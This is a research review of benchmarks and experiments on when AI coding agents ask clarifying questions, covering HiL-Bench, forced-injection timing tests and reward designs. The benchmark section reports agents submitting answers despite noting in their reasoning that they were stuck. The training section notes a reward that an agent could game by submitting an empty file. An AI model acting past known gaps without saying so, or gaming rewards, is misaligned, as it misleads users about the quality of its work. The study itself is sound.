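| GPT-5.3-Codex, software | 67.3% | 2.0% | 23.5% | 56.5% | 33.2% |
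| GPT-5.4, software | 67.3% | 1.3% | 27.0% | 52.3% | 35.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, software | 84.7% | 5.3% | 36.2% | 47.5% | 41.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, software | 69.1% | 9.4% | 34.6% | 26.3% | 29.9% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex, database | 86.0% | 5.3% | 14.0% | 55.3% | 22.3% |
| GPT-5.4, database | 86.0% | 17.3% | 22.7% | 54.3% | 32.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, database | 88.7% | 35.3% | 59.2% | 35.6% | 44.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, database | 90.7% | 39.3% | 61.2% | 54.3% | 57.5% |

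Some figures in the paper's text differ from this table, but not enough to change the overall picture. The text gives scores of 64–88% for software tasks with full information, and best scores of 12% on software and 38% on databases when agents can ask. Its Ask-F1 averages are one to three points higher than the table implies.

The fall from around 70% to below 10% exaggerates how rarely the agents found a gap, because an agent must resolve every blocker in a task to pass. As a rough calculation, an agent that resolves each of four blockers 61% of the time, independently of the others, resolves all four in 14% of attempts. The chance that it resolves all four at least once in three attempts is 36%. Opus 4.6 had this recall on database tasks, and its pass rate was 39%, down from 91%. Most of that drop is what one would expect from an agent that finds three gaps in five on tasks that require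 all of them. Recall is a better guide to how well an agent asks, and on software tasks it was poor for all four models.

Asking more questions did not fix this. On software tasks, Opus 4.6 asked an average of 4.7 questions per task, more than the number of blockers, but only about 1.2 of them addressed a blocker. GPT-5.4 asked 1.8, and about half of them addressed one. Trinh and colleagues regard Ask-F1 and success as tightly linked, but the software results give this little support, because Opus 4.6 had the lowest Ask-F1 of the four models and the highest pass rate.

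The benchmark's full leaderboard adds newer models. GPT-5.5 resolved 55% of the blockers on software tasks, twice the share for GPT-5.4, and its pass rate was 32%, up from 1%. The paper's statement that no model exceeds 50% recall on software is therefore out of date. Claude Opus 4.7's pass rate rose much less, from 9% to 15%, and its recall did not change. On database tasks, GPT-5.5 passed 27%, while both Opus models passed 39%. At least one developer has made fast progress on this benchmark, and the 2026 results for older models may already be a poor guide to what current models do.

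### Noticing a gap and submitting anyway

The previous models of asking did not address whether an agent would notice that a fact was missing. HiL-Bench suggests that noticing is sometimes not enough to make an agent ask. Trinh and colleagues had a language model classify over 3,600 failed attempts. The GPT models mostly acted on a wrong belief without showing any doubt. In one case, GPT-5.4 read that a database column did not exist and still built its query on that column.

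Opus 4.6 more often recognised in its written reasoning that it was stuck, then submitted an answer anyway. When it had nobody to ask, the researchers found this in 45% of the failures in which it pursued the wrong goal or made something up. When it had a tool for asking for help, the share was 40%. The 40% figure is the relevant one here, but each is based on only 20 attempts.

If this pattern is common, recognizing uncertainty better would not be enough to make agents ask. The reporting agent might write in its notes that "quarter" could mean two things, choose the calendar year, and send the report without asking.

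### When the questions come

Gulati and colleagues found that GPT-5.2 asked its first question 43% of the way through the work on average, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked at 50%. In a session of 30 actions, that would be around actions 13 and 15. Of all first questions, 72% came between a quarter and halfway through. Neither model tended to ask before starting.

One of GPT-5.2's questions was "Should I use the FY25 Q1 data or the calendar year Q1?", which is what the reporting agent needs to know. Sonnet 4.5 asked broader questions, such as what format the user would like. When it asked at all, it asked only once per session, while GPT-5.2 averaged 1.7 questions. Yet Sonnet 4.5 completed 11% of its sessions successfully, compared with 3% for GPT-5.2. The comparison covers only seven underlying tasks, and the two models differ in many other ways, so it doesn't show that fewer or broader questions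 work better.

The percentages are harder to interpret than they look, because they depend on how much work follows the question. A question asked at action 10 comes halfway through a run that ends at action 20, but only a quarter of the way through if the answer leads to more work and the run ends at action 40. The percentages also don't show how much of the work before the question relied on a guess.

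Gulati and colleagues conclude that no model asks at the best time. However, they base the best time on their forced-injection experiments, where the clearest effect came from a different benchmark. They also label GPT-5.2 an "over-clarifier" because it asked in 52% of sessions. The instructions in every session were missing something, so the rate alone doesn't justify the label. Some of the gaps may have been harmless, but the rate doesn't show that GPT-5.2 asked about those.

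They also cite Pu and colleagues as independent evidence that agents ask at the wrong points, but the study's results give this little support. Pu and colleagues had a language model check every attempt that included a question for seven kinds of error. It flagged bad timing or order in 0–4% of attempts, depending on the model, and problems with wording in 45–97%, mostly because agents bundled several questions together. The timing figure is low partly because, if an agent began critical work before asking a necessary question, the grader counted this as asking too little. That category covered 21–31% of attempts and presumably includes some late questions, but it also includes agents that never asked about an important gap.

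There is some evidence that agents ask better questions when they explore the code first. When Vijayvargiya and colleagues required agents to ask questions, the prompt listed asking as the first step. The Claude Sonnet models tended to explore the code first anyway, and then asked only for what they could not find there. Qwen 3 Coder and Deepseek-v2 asked immediately, including about details that were in the code. Sonnet 4 got about as much new information from 4.0 questions per issue as Qwen 3 Coder got from 6.0.

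The main evidence that asking up front misses gaps is still the test by Trinh and colleagues. When Opus 4.6 lost access to the databases, it asked about 11% of blockers instead of 61%. The effect is large, but it comes from one model and one kind of task. The drop could be smaller on software tasks, because contradictions were the easiest type of blocker to spot from the request alone, and they make up 31% of blockers there, compared with 13% in the database tasks.

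The test also compares two extremes. An agent without access cannot read the database, whereas the agents in *SWE-Clar* and in Codex's Plan mode can read the available material before they ask. The 11% therefore does not show that a planning phase with full reading access would miss 89% of the gaps. To measure that, someone would need to let an agent read everything and run test queries, have it ask all its questions at that point, and then count the gaps that surfaced later. Until someone does this, the result is good evidence against asking without access to the database but only weak evidence against asking before building.

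### How often asking is warranted

None of these benchmarks measures how often an ordinary request needs a clarifying question. Trinh and colleagues discarded any task that their reference models could pass more than 5% of the time without asking. They also excluded blockers where an experienced developer could guess the missing value, such as three retries or port 8080. These rules suit a test of whether agents can ask, but everyday requests have many gaps with an obvious default, and an agent that stopped for each one would be very frustrating to work with.

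HiL-Bench also has three to five planted blockers in every task, so it can't show whether an agent would avoid asking unnecessary questions when a request is complete. Its precision score penalises bad questions, but it counts a question as good only if it addresses a planted blocker. If an agent asks about a real ambiguity that the annotators overlooked, the tool marks the question as irrelevant. Some of the 74% of Opus 4.6's software questions that didn't match a blocker may therefore have been reasonable.

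The other designs handle this better, though not completely. Vijayvargiya and colleagues mixed complete issues with summaries, so they could count needless questions. Pu and colleagues kept some tasks that agents reliably solved despite the deletion. But both teams chose the mix of tasks themselves. The deletion turned out to be harmless in only 15 of the 233 candidate tasks that Pu and colleagues generated from TheAgentCompany. However, they had deliberately deleted information that looked important, whereas users who forget to mention something don't choose what to leave out.

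Whether to deploy an agent that asks depends heavily on what share of the requests it receives are incomplete. Under the strong prompt, Claude Sonnet 3.5 asked questions about 90% of summaries and 36% of complete issues. At those rates, if half of all requests are incomplete, 29% of the requests it asks about need no question, and the agent would seem careful. If only one in ten is incomplete, that share rises to 78%, and users would probably find it a nuisance.

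### A user who always answers

In all of these studies, the user is played by a language model or a script around one. It replies immediately, has the right answer ready, and doesn't get annoyed. Vijayvargiya and colleagues acknowledge that their simulated user may be more cooperative than real ones. It also knew which files to change, which someone reporting a bug often wouldn't. A real manager might take an hour to answer "whichever quarters we used last time", and she might be wrong about which ones those were.

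These conditions make asking look better than it would in practice, because it delays nothing and always brings reliable information. They also leave out that a person can correct an agent by reviewing its work and objecting. An agent that guesses wrong in HiL-Bench fails, but in practice it may get a second chance.

Brehme, Steenhoek and Breu (2026), in *SWE-DIVE*, make a related criticism of Ambig-SWE and similar benchmarks. They argue that real users not only supply missing details of a fixed task but also add requirements as they see the work take shape, and sometimes change their minds. Ambig-SWE's simulated user does respond to the agent's questions, so the criticism is partly unfair in describing the earlier benchmarks as following a process that does not adapt to what the agent asks. But this user's requirements never change, and it speaks only when asked.

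Their alternative gives the simulated user the full issue, the reference solution and, after each turn, the agent's code changes. The simulated user then decides what to request or correct next. It plays one of three roles: an expert who makes small and precise corrections, a vague requester who delegates most decisions, or someone who reverses the goal partway through. The roles come from SWE-chat, a collection of recorded coding sessions. A second model checks each message before the agent sees it.

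In a trial run on one bug, the agent succeeded with the expert and with the user who changed course. With the vague user, it fixed the bug but rewrote so much else that ten previously passing tests failed. A pilot with 11 tasks found little difference between the roles. The agent passed all the target tests in two tasks with the expert, two with the user who changed course and one with the vague user. Brehme and colleagues call these results preliminary, and there are far too few to rank anything. The design is still useful here because it lets an agent guess, show its work and recover, as OpenAI's guidance recommends. But the simulated user has seen the reference solution, so it probably catches wrong guesses more reliably than most people would.

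Another response is to base the simulated user on a real one. In *SWE-WhatIf*, Kim, Wu and Kim (2026) used language models to extract from 89 recorded sessions between developers and coding agents what each developer wanted, what they would accept, and what led them to raise or drop each request. A simulated user then works through this record with a new agent. For example, it might object to an early commit, but only if the new agent commits early.

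Kim and colleagues compared SWE-WhatIf with a simple simulator that received the same wants and standards but not the conditions for raising them. This is close to giving a model a list of requirements and telling it to act as the user. A language model rated how closely each simulated reply matched the real developer's, on a scale from 0 to 100. The simple simulator scored 26 and SWE-WhatIf scored 53. In 78% of its sessions, the simple simulator also asked for something before the real developer did, compared with 33% for SWE-WhatIf.

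They then tested whether the simulators responded sensibly to a change in the agent's behaviour. They told one agent to repeat the actions the real developer had objected to and another to avoid them. The second agent should do better if the simulated user is faithful. Counting ties as half, it won 66% of comparisons when SWE-WhatIf simulated the user. With the three rival simulators, it won between 51% and 56% on the same measure, which was not significantly better than chance.

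Simulators that work from lists of goals do have this weakness, but it applies only partly to the benchmarks in this section. Kim and colleagues list HiL-Bench and Ambig-SWE among the work that relies on synthetic goals or personas. However, the tool in HiL-Bench only answers questions, so it can't raise a requirement too early. It has the opposite faults, since it never volunteers anything and its answers are always exact. The best simulator's score of 53 also leaves plenty of room for error, and in 52% of its sessions SWE-WhatIf asked for extra work that the real developer had never requested.

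Kim and colleagues' scoring method may prove more useful for studying check-ins than their simulated replies. They multiply the share of goals the agent met by (r + 1)/(s + 1), where r is the number of messages the real developer sent after the opening request and s is the number the simulated user sent. Suppose the real developer sent five messages and the new agent meets 80% of the goals. If the simulated user sends three, the score is 0.8 × 6/4, or 1.2. If it sends 11, the score is 0.4. A reply to a question counts the same as a correction, so asking raises the score only if the question saves at least two later messages or leads to better work. This puts asking and guessing on the same scale, which pass rates and Ask-F1 do not, but it assumes that answering a quick question takes as much effort as explaining what went wrong.

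The recordings limit what this method can show about asking. The test of adaptation needs an action that the developer objected to, so all 89 sessions include at least one, and sessions that went smoothly are missing. Each recording also contains only what the developer happened to say. If a new agent asks a good question that the original agent never asked, such as whether the company's fiscal year starts in February, the recording may not contain the answer.

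## Experiments that change when the answer arrives

An agent that asks late may also use a weaker model or have a harder task than one that asks early, so comparing their results doesn't isolate the effect of timing. Some researchers have controlled the timing by sending the agent the missing information at set points or limiting when it may ask, while keeping the task and its tests the same.

### Supplying the missing fact on a schedule

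Gulati and colleagues tested agents on 84 of the tasks that Pu and colleagues had made incomplete by deleting information from the instructions. They removed the agents' tool for asking questions and supplied the deleted information partway through the work, a method they call forced injection. The tasks include 36 from MCP-Atlas, 30 from TheAgentCompany and 18 from SWE-Bench Pro. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash attempted all of them, and DeepSeek V3.2 attempted only those from MCP-Atlas.

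To set the schedule, the researchers ran each model three times on the complete version of each task and averaged the number of actions. They then sent the message at 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of this average, but never before the first action. If a model averages 20 actions on a task, the 30% message comes at action 6. In one baseline condition, the agent had the complete instructions from the start, and in the other it never got the missing information. With three attempts in each of the seven conditions, the experiment took 6,048 runs.

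The message reads like an afterthought from the user, such as "By the way, please give me the result in CSV format." The table gives pass@3 for missing goals and missing inputs. A pair is one model on one task.

| When the agent got the information | MCP-Atlas, goal (18 pairs) | MCP-Atlas, input (28 pairs) | SWE-Bench Pro, goal (21 pairs) | SWE-Bench Pro, input (24 pairs) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In the complete instructions | 0.80 | 0.57 | 0.83 | 0.83 |
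| At 10% | 0.78 | 0.46 | 0.86 | 1.00 |
| At 30% | 0.50 | 0.36 | 0.81 | 0.92 |
| At 50% | 0.44 | 0.36 | 0.67 | 0.79 |
| At 70% | 0.39 | 0.32 | 0.81 | 0.79 |
| At 90% | 0.39 | 0.25 | 0.71 | 0.75 |
| Never | 0.40 | 0.33 | 0.46 | 0.63 |

Timing had the clearest effect when the goal was missing on MCP-Atlas. An agent that learned the goal 10% of the way through a run did almost as well as one that knew it from the start. At 30%, most of the benefit was gone, and at 70% the answer made no difference.

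One of these tasks asked for data in a format suitable for spreadsheets. The user wanted CSV, but without an answer the models produced JSON, a format for passing data between programs. When the answer came at 10%, they wrote CSV from the start. At 50%, two of the three models had to discard three to five actions. At 90%, all of them had already finished in the wrong format.

### Checking the headline claims

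Gulati and colleagues conclude that an answer about the goal loses nearly all its value after 10% of the work. That is a fair description of the MCP-Atlas result, but MCP-Atlas tasks take only 6 to 20 actions. An answer given at 10% therefore arrives at the first or second action, which is close to asking up front. In a six-action task, answers given at 10% and 30% both arrive at the first action.

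The result also can't show whether the window is a share of the task or a fixed number of actions. If it is a share, 10% of a 300-action coding task gives the agent 30 actions to settle the goal, though by action 30 the reporting agent has already built its table on calendar quarters. If it is a fixed number, the agent might have only two actions, even on a long task.

The samples are small too. Each pair either passes or fails, so the fall from 0.78 to 0.50 means 9 pairs passed instead of 14. Some of these pairs share a task and differ only in the model, so they aren't independent. The researchers left out every pair with an incomplete run in any condition, which reduced the MCP-Atlas data from 144 pairs to 74. On SWE-Bench Pro, the sample sizes for the four kinds of gap add up to 88 pairs, but 18 tasks and three models make only 54. Some pairs must therefore count more than once, although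 the paper's stated rule is to count each pair under only one kind.

The MCP-Atlas figures don't support the second claim, that an answer about an input keeps its value until about halfway. Compared with no answer, an answer about an input raised pass@3 by 0.13 at 10%, but by only 0.03 at 30% and at 50%. The gain from an answer about a goal fell from 0.38 at 10% to 0.10 at 30%. Both gains shrank by about three quarters between 10% and 30%, and the input curve looks flatter mainly because it started lower.

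On SWE-Bench Pro, the order was the reverse of the prediction. An answer about the goal that arrived 90% of the way through a run kept more than half of the gain it gave at 10%, while an answer about an input kept about a third. Given the sample sizes, I wouldn't read much into that either.

The paper's results contradict the abstract's strongest claim, that asking about anything after the halfway point is worse than never asking. Across the three benchmarks and all kinds of gap, there are 22 results for answers that arrive 70% or 90% of the way through. Twelve are better than with no answer, four are equal and six are worse. The largest deficit, 0.20, comes from a single pair out of five. All eight results on SWE-Bench Pro are better than with no answer, including 0.71 against 0.46 when an answer about the goal arrives at 90%.

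That comparison has some problems of its own:

- The baseline may include up to four extra pairs. A score of 0.46 fits 11 passes out of 24, and if the three extra pairs all failed, the matching baseline would be 11 out of 21, or 0.52. An answer at 90% would still be better.
- Some SWE-Bench Pro tasks have an expected length of one action, so all five messages come at the first action. For these tasks, the "90%" answer is really an early one.
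- A short message may stand out more than the same fact in a long set of instructions. When the researchers sent the missing input at 10%, the agents scored 1.00, compared with 0.83 with complete instructions. Gulati and colleagues suggest this explanation as well as chance.

Late answers probably help in coding, but by an uncertain amount. A likely reason they help is that the tests check only the final files, and an agent can rewrite files, contrary to the assumption in the commitment model.

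TheAgentCompany, the benchmark closest to the quarterly report, gives almost no information about timing because its tasks were too hard. On the tasks tested with a missing goal, pass@3 was only 0.20 even when the agent had complete instructions. It was 0.12 when the agent got no answer and between 0.08 and 0.12 when the answer came at any of the five points. On the tasks tested with a missing constraint, every score was zero.

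The researchers also looked for the latest point at which an answer was significantly better than none. They found one only for goals and constraints, at 30%, and only in tasks where the missing information was essential. They found no such point for inputs, even at 10%. The body of the paper describes earlier answers as always better, with no sharp cutoff. That reading is more cautious than the abstract's and fits the figures better.

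A forced message also differs from the answer to a question because the agent didn't ask for it and may not know which of its assumptions to change. One message from the experiment reads, in part, "last month of 2022. Also, 0.50." An agent that had asked what threshold to use would understand the 0.50 immediately, but one that hadn't asked has to work out what it refers to. Real answers might therefore stay useful later in a run than these messages did.

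### Wasted work and agreement between models

Gulati and colleagues also counted wasted work, meaning actions before the message that don't appear in the run with complete instructions.

| Benchmark | Answer at 10% | 30% | 50% | 70% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MCP-Atlas | 38.4% | 39.7% | 49.2% | 52.6% | 52.9% |
| TheAgentCompany | 0.0% | 9.6% | 13.7% | 17.6% | 21.7% |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 0.7 actions | 4.3 actions | 5.0 actions | 8.3 actions | 10.4 actions |

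Waste grows with delay on all three benchmarks, a more consistent pattern than the one in the pass rates. The researchers acknowledge that the waste figures are upper limits. For example, an agent that doesn't know which table holds the customer records may list all the tables to find out, and these actions count as waste even though the agent learns from them. Two runs with identical instructions can also differ, so some of the 38% on MCP-Atlas may be unrelated to the missing fact.

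On SWE-Bench Pro, agents that got an answer 90% of the way through a run had wasted about ten actions by then, but they still passed more often than agents that got no answer. The delay there mostly wastes time and compute, at least when the agent can still change its work.

The waste figures also don't explain the steep fall on MCP-Atlas. Between 10% and 30%, waste rose by about one percentage point, while the gain from learning the goal fell by almost three quarters. The waste figures combine all kinds of gap, so waste from missing goals may have risen faster. Or models may be bad at changing course, even when they have little to undo.

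In *Are Large Reasoning Models Interruptible?*, Wu, Miroyan and colleagues (2025) gave models maths and programming problems, let them reason for between 10% and 90% of their usual length, and then sent new information that changed the problem. In the programming problems, the update could change the starter code or add a constraint. The models hadn't run commands or edited files, so they had nothing to undo outside their own reasoning. Accuracy still fell by up to 60% when the update came late.

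Wu and colleagues attributed about 80% of the errors from updates at 30% to what they call self-doubt, where the model fails to check the new information and use it. A short addition to the prompt removed the problem on easier maths tasks and reduced it on harder maths and programming tasks. The main results come from fairly small open models, and each task was a single exchange, so agents built on stronger models may cope better. Part of the harm from a late answer may come from a weakness that developers can fix, but they can't undo an email the agent has already sent.

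Gulati and colleagues compared the models using Kendall's tau, which measures how similarly two models rank the same results, from −1 for opposite orders to 1 for identical ones. Tau was 0.78 to 0.87 on TheAgentCompany and 0.34 to 0.67 on all the benchmarks together. They conclude that the effect of timing depends mostly on the task, not the model.

This measure can't support that conclusion, because it compares pass rates. Two models that do well on the same tasks and badly on the same tasks will agree closely even if timing affects neither. Agreement was highest on TheAgentCompany, where timing had the least effect. The high values show that models tend to do badly on the same tasks.

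### Questions before coding or throughout

Forced injection controls when the answer arrives, but the agent doesn't ask for it. Li and colleagues instead let agents ask their own questions in an experiment on the 100 *SWE-Clar* tasks. Two models, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna and GLM-5.3 Flash, tried each task in two ways. In one, the agent followed the benchmark's usual order, asking questions until it chose to stop and then building the software without further help. In the other, it could switch between asking and coding until it delivered the software.

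A task passed only if the software met every acceptance test. A separate copy of the agent also answered questions about what the client wanted, and a language model graded its answers. The table includes two baselines, one with no client to ask and one with all the requirements supplied at the start.

| Condition | Luna: tasks passed | Luna: understanding score | Flash: tasks passed | Flash: understanding score |
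|---|---|---|---|---|
| No client to ask | 6% | 41.4% | 5% | 35.1% |
| Questions throughout | 26% | 59.0% | 13% | 50.9% |
| Questions before coding | 49% | 71.8% | 39% | 73.2% |
| All requirements supplied | 75% | 93.1% | 71% | 96.2% |

Luna passed 30 tasks only when it asked before coding, and 7 only when it could ask throughout. For Flash, the numbers were 29 and 3. Both differences are very unlikely to be due to chance.

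Li and colleagues suggest that answers that arrive during coding repeatedly change the agent's earlier understanding and decisions. When answers, old assumptions and revised code are mixed together, the agent may treat an assumption it has already dropped as a current requirement. They cite the lower understanding scores as indirect support.

But those scores would also be lower if the agents had asked fewer useful questions. During the separate question phase, the agent can't build anything and is instructed to find out how the client will use the software and what inputs and outputs to expect. An agent that can start coding at any time may do so before it has asked enough, which would fit how rarely agents ask questions in the benchmarks. Li and colleagues don't report how many questions the agents asked in each workflow, so their experiment can't separate the two explanations.

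The second workflow also let the agents ask everything first, so they did worse with more freedom. That is a good argument for making them ask before they build. It is weaker evidence about the value of an answer halfway through, because nobody controlled when the agents asked.

There are two other reasons for caution. These models were by far the cheapest of the nine in the study, at about 10 cents per task, compared with $5.39 for GPT-6 Astra. Astra passed 67% of the tasks when it asked questions first, but Li and colleagues didn't test it or any other strong model asking questions throughout. The simulated client also has every requirement from the start and never changes them, so an agent that asks good enough questions can learn everything before it writes any code. That won't be true of every real project.

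The agents stopped asking long before that point. Excluding conversations with an unusual number of questions, the nine models had obtained the full details of only 34% to 54% of the hidden requirements, on average, when they ended the conversation. They could infer some of the rest from the files. Better questions before coding could therefore improve results further, and the gap between 49% and 75% for Luna gives an idea of how much.

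More questions aren't always better, though. *ICAE-Bench* (Peng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) had agents build whole software projects from a vague request and let them ask a limited number of questions at any time. On 50 of the smaller projects, GLM-5.1 passed 22.9% of test cases with a limit of 8 questions, 37.4% with 16 and 34.4% with 24. It uncovered 57.9% of the hidden requirements with a limit of 8 and 71.4% with 24. The small drop in the pass rate from 16 to 24 may be noise, but raising the limit beyond 16 didn't improve the software.

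They also tested whether having every answer before starting was enough. In one condition, they added all the available answers to the vague request as a list. In another, they gave the agent a single, well-organised specification. Four of the six models did better with the specification, although the list came just as early. An agent that asks first may therefore need to turn the answers into one consistent plan before it builds, which is roughly what Li and colleagues recommend.

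The form of an answer can matter even more than when it arrives. When Peng and colleagues placed example inputs and outputs in the agent's workspace as files it could run, GLM-5.1's pass rate rose from 37.4% to 61.8%. The agent could have got the same examples by asking in both conditions. For the quarterly report, last year's figures by fiscal quarter may be more useful than the sentence "use fiscal quarters", because the agent can check its totals against them.

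The Upwork conversations behind *SWE-Clar* offer some support for asking early, since on average 69.2% of the later requirements came in the first quarter of the job. But Li and colleagues chose jobs with at least eight milestones each. If such a job lasts four months, the first quarter is a month, and a freelancer could easily have started coding by then.

The conversations also show when a requirement came up, but not when the client first knew it. A client who mentions the refund policy in week ten might have been able to explain it on the first day if asked. The remaining 31% may therefore include requirements that early questions would have uncovered.

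### When users react to what they see

Some people can't or won't answer detailed questions until they have something to look at. *SWE-INTERACT* (Raghavendra, Gunjal and colleagues, 2026) models its simulated user on the most common type of user in a large set of recorded coding sessions, an expert who gives a brief request and then criticises the result. It uses 75 tasks from three existing coding benchmarks. The simulated user starts with a vague request and approves almost any reasonable plan. After each version, it reads the code in the agent's workspace and raises one problem at a time. If the agent asks several questions at once, the user answers only one or tells it to use its judgment.

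The table compares this with the original tasks, where the agent gets all the requirements at the start and works alone. Both versions use the same final tests.

| Model | All requirements at the start | Requirements emerge during the work |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 50.7% | 26.7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 48.0% | 24.7% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 29.3% | 17.3% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 25.3% | 14.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 21.3% | 18.8% |

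The agents also used up to 3.9 times as many steps. The researchers had GPT-5.5 assign causes to 287 failed attempts. About a third of the labels were for forgotten requirements, which the user had stated earlier but the agent never implemented. Another third were for ordinary technical mistakes.

In one case, a user asked an agent to make a messaging library notify consumers, the programs that read messages from a queue, when it cancelled them. Later, the user asked for a way to promote one consumer over another, and then for the demoted consumer to get the same notification. The agent built the promotion feature but left out the notification for manual promotions. Li and colleagues suspect that this kind of failure happens when questions and coding mix.

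Late requirements explain only part of the drop. Raghavendra and colleagues also tested a more neutral user, which introduces the requirements when the agent asks and, in their example, gives most of them in its first message. With this user, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 each solved 29.3% of the tasks. When the model that played the neutral user also played the demanding one, Opus 4.8 solved 22.7% and GPT-5.5 solved 25.3%. Revealing the requirements slowly accounts for perhaps 4 to 7 points of a drop of more than 20. When a different model played the demanding user, Opus 4.8 solved 30.7%, slightly more than with the neutral user.

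Much of the drop must have another cause, possibly that the simulated user doesn't pass on every requirement. About 12% of the failure labels were for requirements that the agent never received, and Raghavendra and colleagues regard these as faults in the benchmark.

*Benchmarking Coding Agents under Evolving Requirements* (Feng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found the opposite effect. The study tested 12 models on 61 tasks in which a piece of software grows through two to eight stages. On average, the models completed 40.3% of the tasks when they received all the requirements at the start and 51.6% when the requirements came in stages. Every model did better with staged requirements. When the user also reported failures, the average rose to 64.1%.

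Part of this improvement probably comes from extra attempts. An agent given all the requirements at once gets one session, while an agent that works in stages gets a new turn with each request and can look over its code again. The simulated user is also unusually well informed. Before each request, a program tests which parts of the request the software already meets, and the user asks only for the rest. The user in *SWE-INTERACT*, by contrast, has to judge the code by reading it and doesn't know what the final tests check.

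The kind of requirement also matters. An agent can handle late additions without much loss, but a late correction to its basic assumption, such as "I meant fiscal quarters," is likely to cause far more rework because it makes the existing table wrong. Feng and colleagues tested additions, checking that their reference solution could satisfy each new requirement without breaking earlier ones. One task starts with a menu for creating connected shapes in a drawing program, and a later request is for the connecting lines to follow when someone drags a shape. Even with additions, 11.4% of the requirements that had been working failed at a later check.

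### Gaps that appear only during the work

The *SWE-Clar* agents could read the supplied files before asking, so their result is consistent with the HiL-Bench finding that Claude Opus 4.6 asked about far fewer gaps when it couldn't see the databases. Both results support having an agent explore first, ask about every gap it has found, and only then start work that depends on the answers.

Exploration won't reveal every gap. The reporting agent might read every file and find nothing unusual, then discover while adding up the sales that some refunds belong to a different quarter from the original purchase. Feng and colleagues judged that 85 of the 147 later requirements in their tasks depended on new information from the user or on a discovery that wasn't available earlier. Careful early questions might have brought out some of this information, since some users might already have known the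 answer.

When such information arrived, the agents implemented the new behaviour correctly at the first attempt in 77.3% of cases, although they sometimes left earlier requirements unfinished. Together with the SWE-Bench Pro results, this is a reasonable argument against continuing with a guess just because the task is half done. A late question can be well worth asking if the software is still easy to change.

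None of these experiments measures the time from when the agent could first have noticed such a gap to when it gets an answer, which is the delay that matters most. Gulati and colleagues count from the start of the task, so an answer at 50% could come long after the gap was obvious from the request, or just one action after the agent could first have found it. If the refund problem first appears at action 18, the useful comparison is between asking at action 18 and asking at action 25, because the agent could not have asked about it at action 2.

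## Training an agent to decide when to ask

Reinforcement learning can teach an agent when to ask only if asking at a better moment earns more reward. Many algorithms learn by comparing several attempts at the same task. Suppose the reporting agent asks about fiscal quarters at action 2 in one attempt and at action 30 in another. If both attempts earn the same reward, training won't favour the earlier question. Several groups have trained models to ask for information or help, but most of their rewards don't depend on how much work the agent has done before asking.

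### Paying for each gap the agent finds

Trinh and colleagues trained Qwen3 32B, an open model with 32 billion parameters, on tasks from HiL-Bench, where the agent can ask for missing requirements at any step. They used LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original weights unchanged. They ran separate training for software and database tasks, each with 120 tasks for training and 30 for testing. The agent had the same tools as the commercial models in the benchmark, so it could work on the task between questions.

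The agent earns 0.3 for each question that targets a blocker and loses 0.1 for each one that is irrelevant or repeats a question it has already resolved. At the end, it also earns a reward equal to the share of blockers it found. The researchers didn't use Ask-F1 directly because one score at the end of a long task gives the algorithm too little feedback.

Take the earlier example of a quarterly report with four gaps, in which the agent asks five questions and three of them hit different gaps. The agent's reward is

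3 × 0.3 − 2 × 0.1 + 3/4 = 1.45

This formula includes neither the step number nor the test result. The agent earns 1.45 whether it starts asking at step 2, before it has built anything, or at step 90, when it has finished a report that uses the wrong calendar. An agent that asked four perfect questions and then submitted an empty file would earn the maximum of 2.2.

The reward also penalizes extra questions less than Ask-F1 does. An agent that asks 11 questions and finds all four gaps gets a reward of 1.5, slightly more than the agent that asks five questions, although its Ask-F1 is lower (0.53 against 0.67). With four gaps, an extra question raises the reward on average if it has more than about a 15% chance of finding another gap, which is a low threshold for interrupting someone.

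Training improved precision, recall and pass@3 on the test tasks in both domains. A model trained only on database tasks also asked better questions on software tasks, and vice versa, though these gains were smaller. The paper plots the gains but gives no numbers for them in its text or appendix. With 30 test tasks, each task counts for 3.3 percentage points of the pass rate, so chance could easily produce a small gain.

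Trinh and colleagues conclude from the transfer that the model has learned to detect uncertainty it can't resolve alone. The transfer suggests that the model learned more than the typical gaps of one domain, and the higher precision suggests it wasn't just asking more questions. But every HiL-Bench task has gaps, so a habit of asking a few specific questions about any task would also transfer and produce a good score.

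The reward discourages asking too early, since a question the agent asks before opening the database is likely to miss and lose 0.1. But once the agent has found a gap, the reward doesn't penalize it for waiting, even if the late question makes it rebuild its table, as long as it asks before it runs out of steps.

### Putting a price on questions

In *Training Proactive and Personalized LLM Agents*, Sun, Zhou and colleagues (2025) penalized an agent for the effort its questions required from the user. They trained Seed-OSS-36B, an open model with 36 billion parameters, on software and web research tasks. In the software training, the agent read a repository and listed the functions that a repair would have to change, without making the repair. It could question a simulated user at any point, and most of its prompts were deliberately vague.

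The agent earned reward for a list that matched the correct functions. It gained another 0.05 if all its questions were easy to answer from the original, precise instructions. It lost 0.1 for each question the user couldn't answer, and 0.5 for each one that would require extra work from the user, such as inspecting code.

A third part of the reward depended on the user's preferences. Sun and colleagues wrote 20 preferences, used 12 for training and kept 8 for testing. Some are rules about the number or position of questions, including one named "only_begin". A rule about position makes the reward depend on timing, but it teaches the agent to obey a user who has said when to ask, and most users won't know in advance when a gap will turn up.

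The researchers also trained versions with parts of the reward removed. The table gives the results on software tasks with vague prompts.

| Reward in training | Match with correct functions (F1) | Sessions with low user effort | Preference followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 38.6 | 43.7% | 69.1% |
| Task only | 56.8 | 42.5% | 57.4% |
| Task and effort | 55.5 | 87.2% | 47.3% |
| Task and preferences | 53.4 | 37.8% | 94.2% |
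| All three | 56.3 | 75.6% | 89.3% |

The four trained versions found the right functions about equally well but differed in how they treated the user. Each improved on what its reward covered. Training on the task alone barely changed the effort score, which is a reason to doubt that an agent rewarded only for passing tests will learn to time its questions well.

One in 13 training prompts was precise, so the agent also saw requests that needed no question. Sun and colleagues report that the trained agent asked about vague prompts and mostly did not ask about precise ones. This is better evidence than HiL-Bench's training run that a model can learn to recognise missing information. In a follow-up study, real users were also more satisfied with the trained agents on coding tasks.

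The evaluation comes close to penalizing rework. If the agent gives a wrong solution to a vague prompt without asking, the session counts as high-effort because the user has to find and correct the error. The reward formula, however, penalizes only questions. The agent also could only read files during the software training, so it had no edits to undo when an answer came late.

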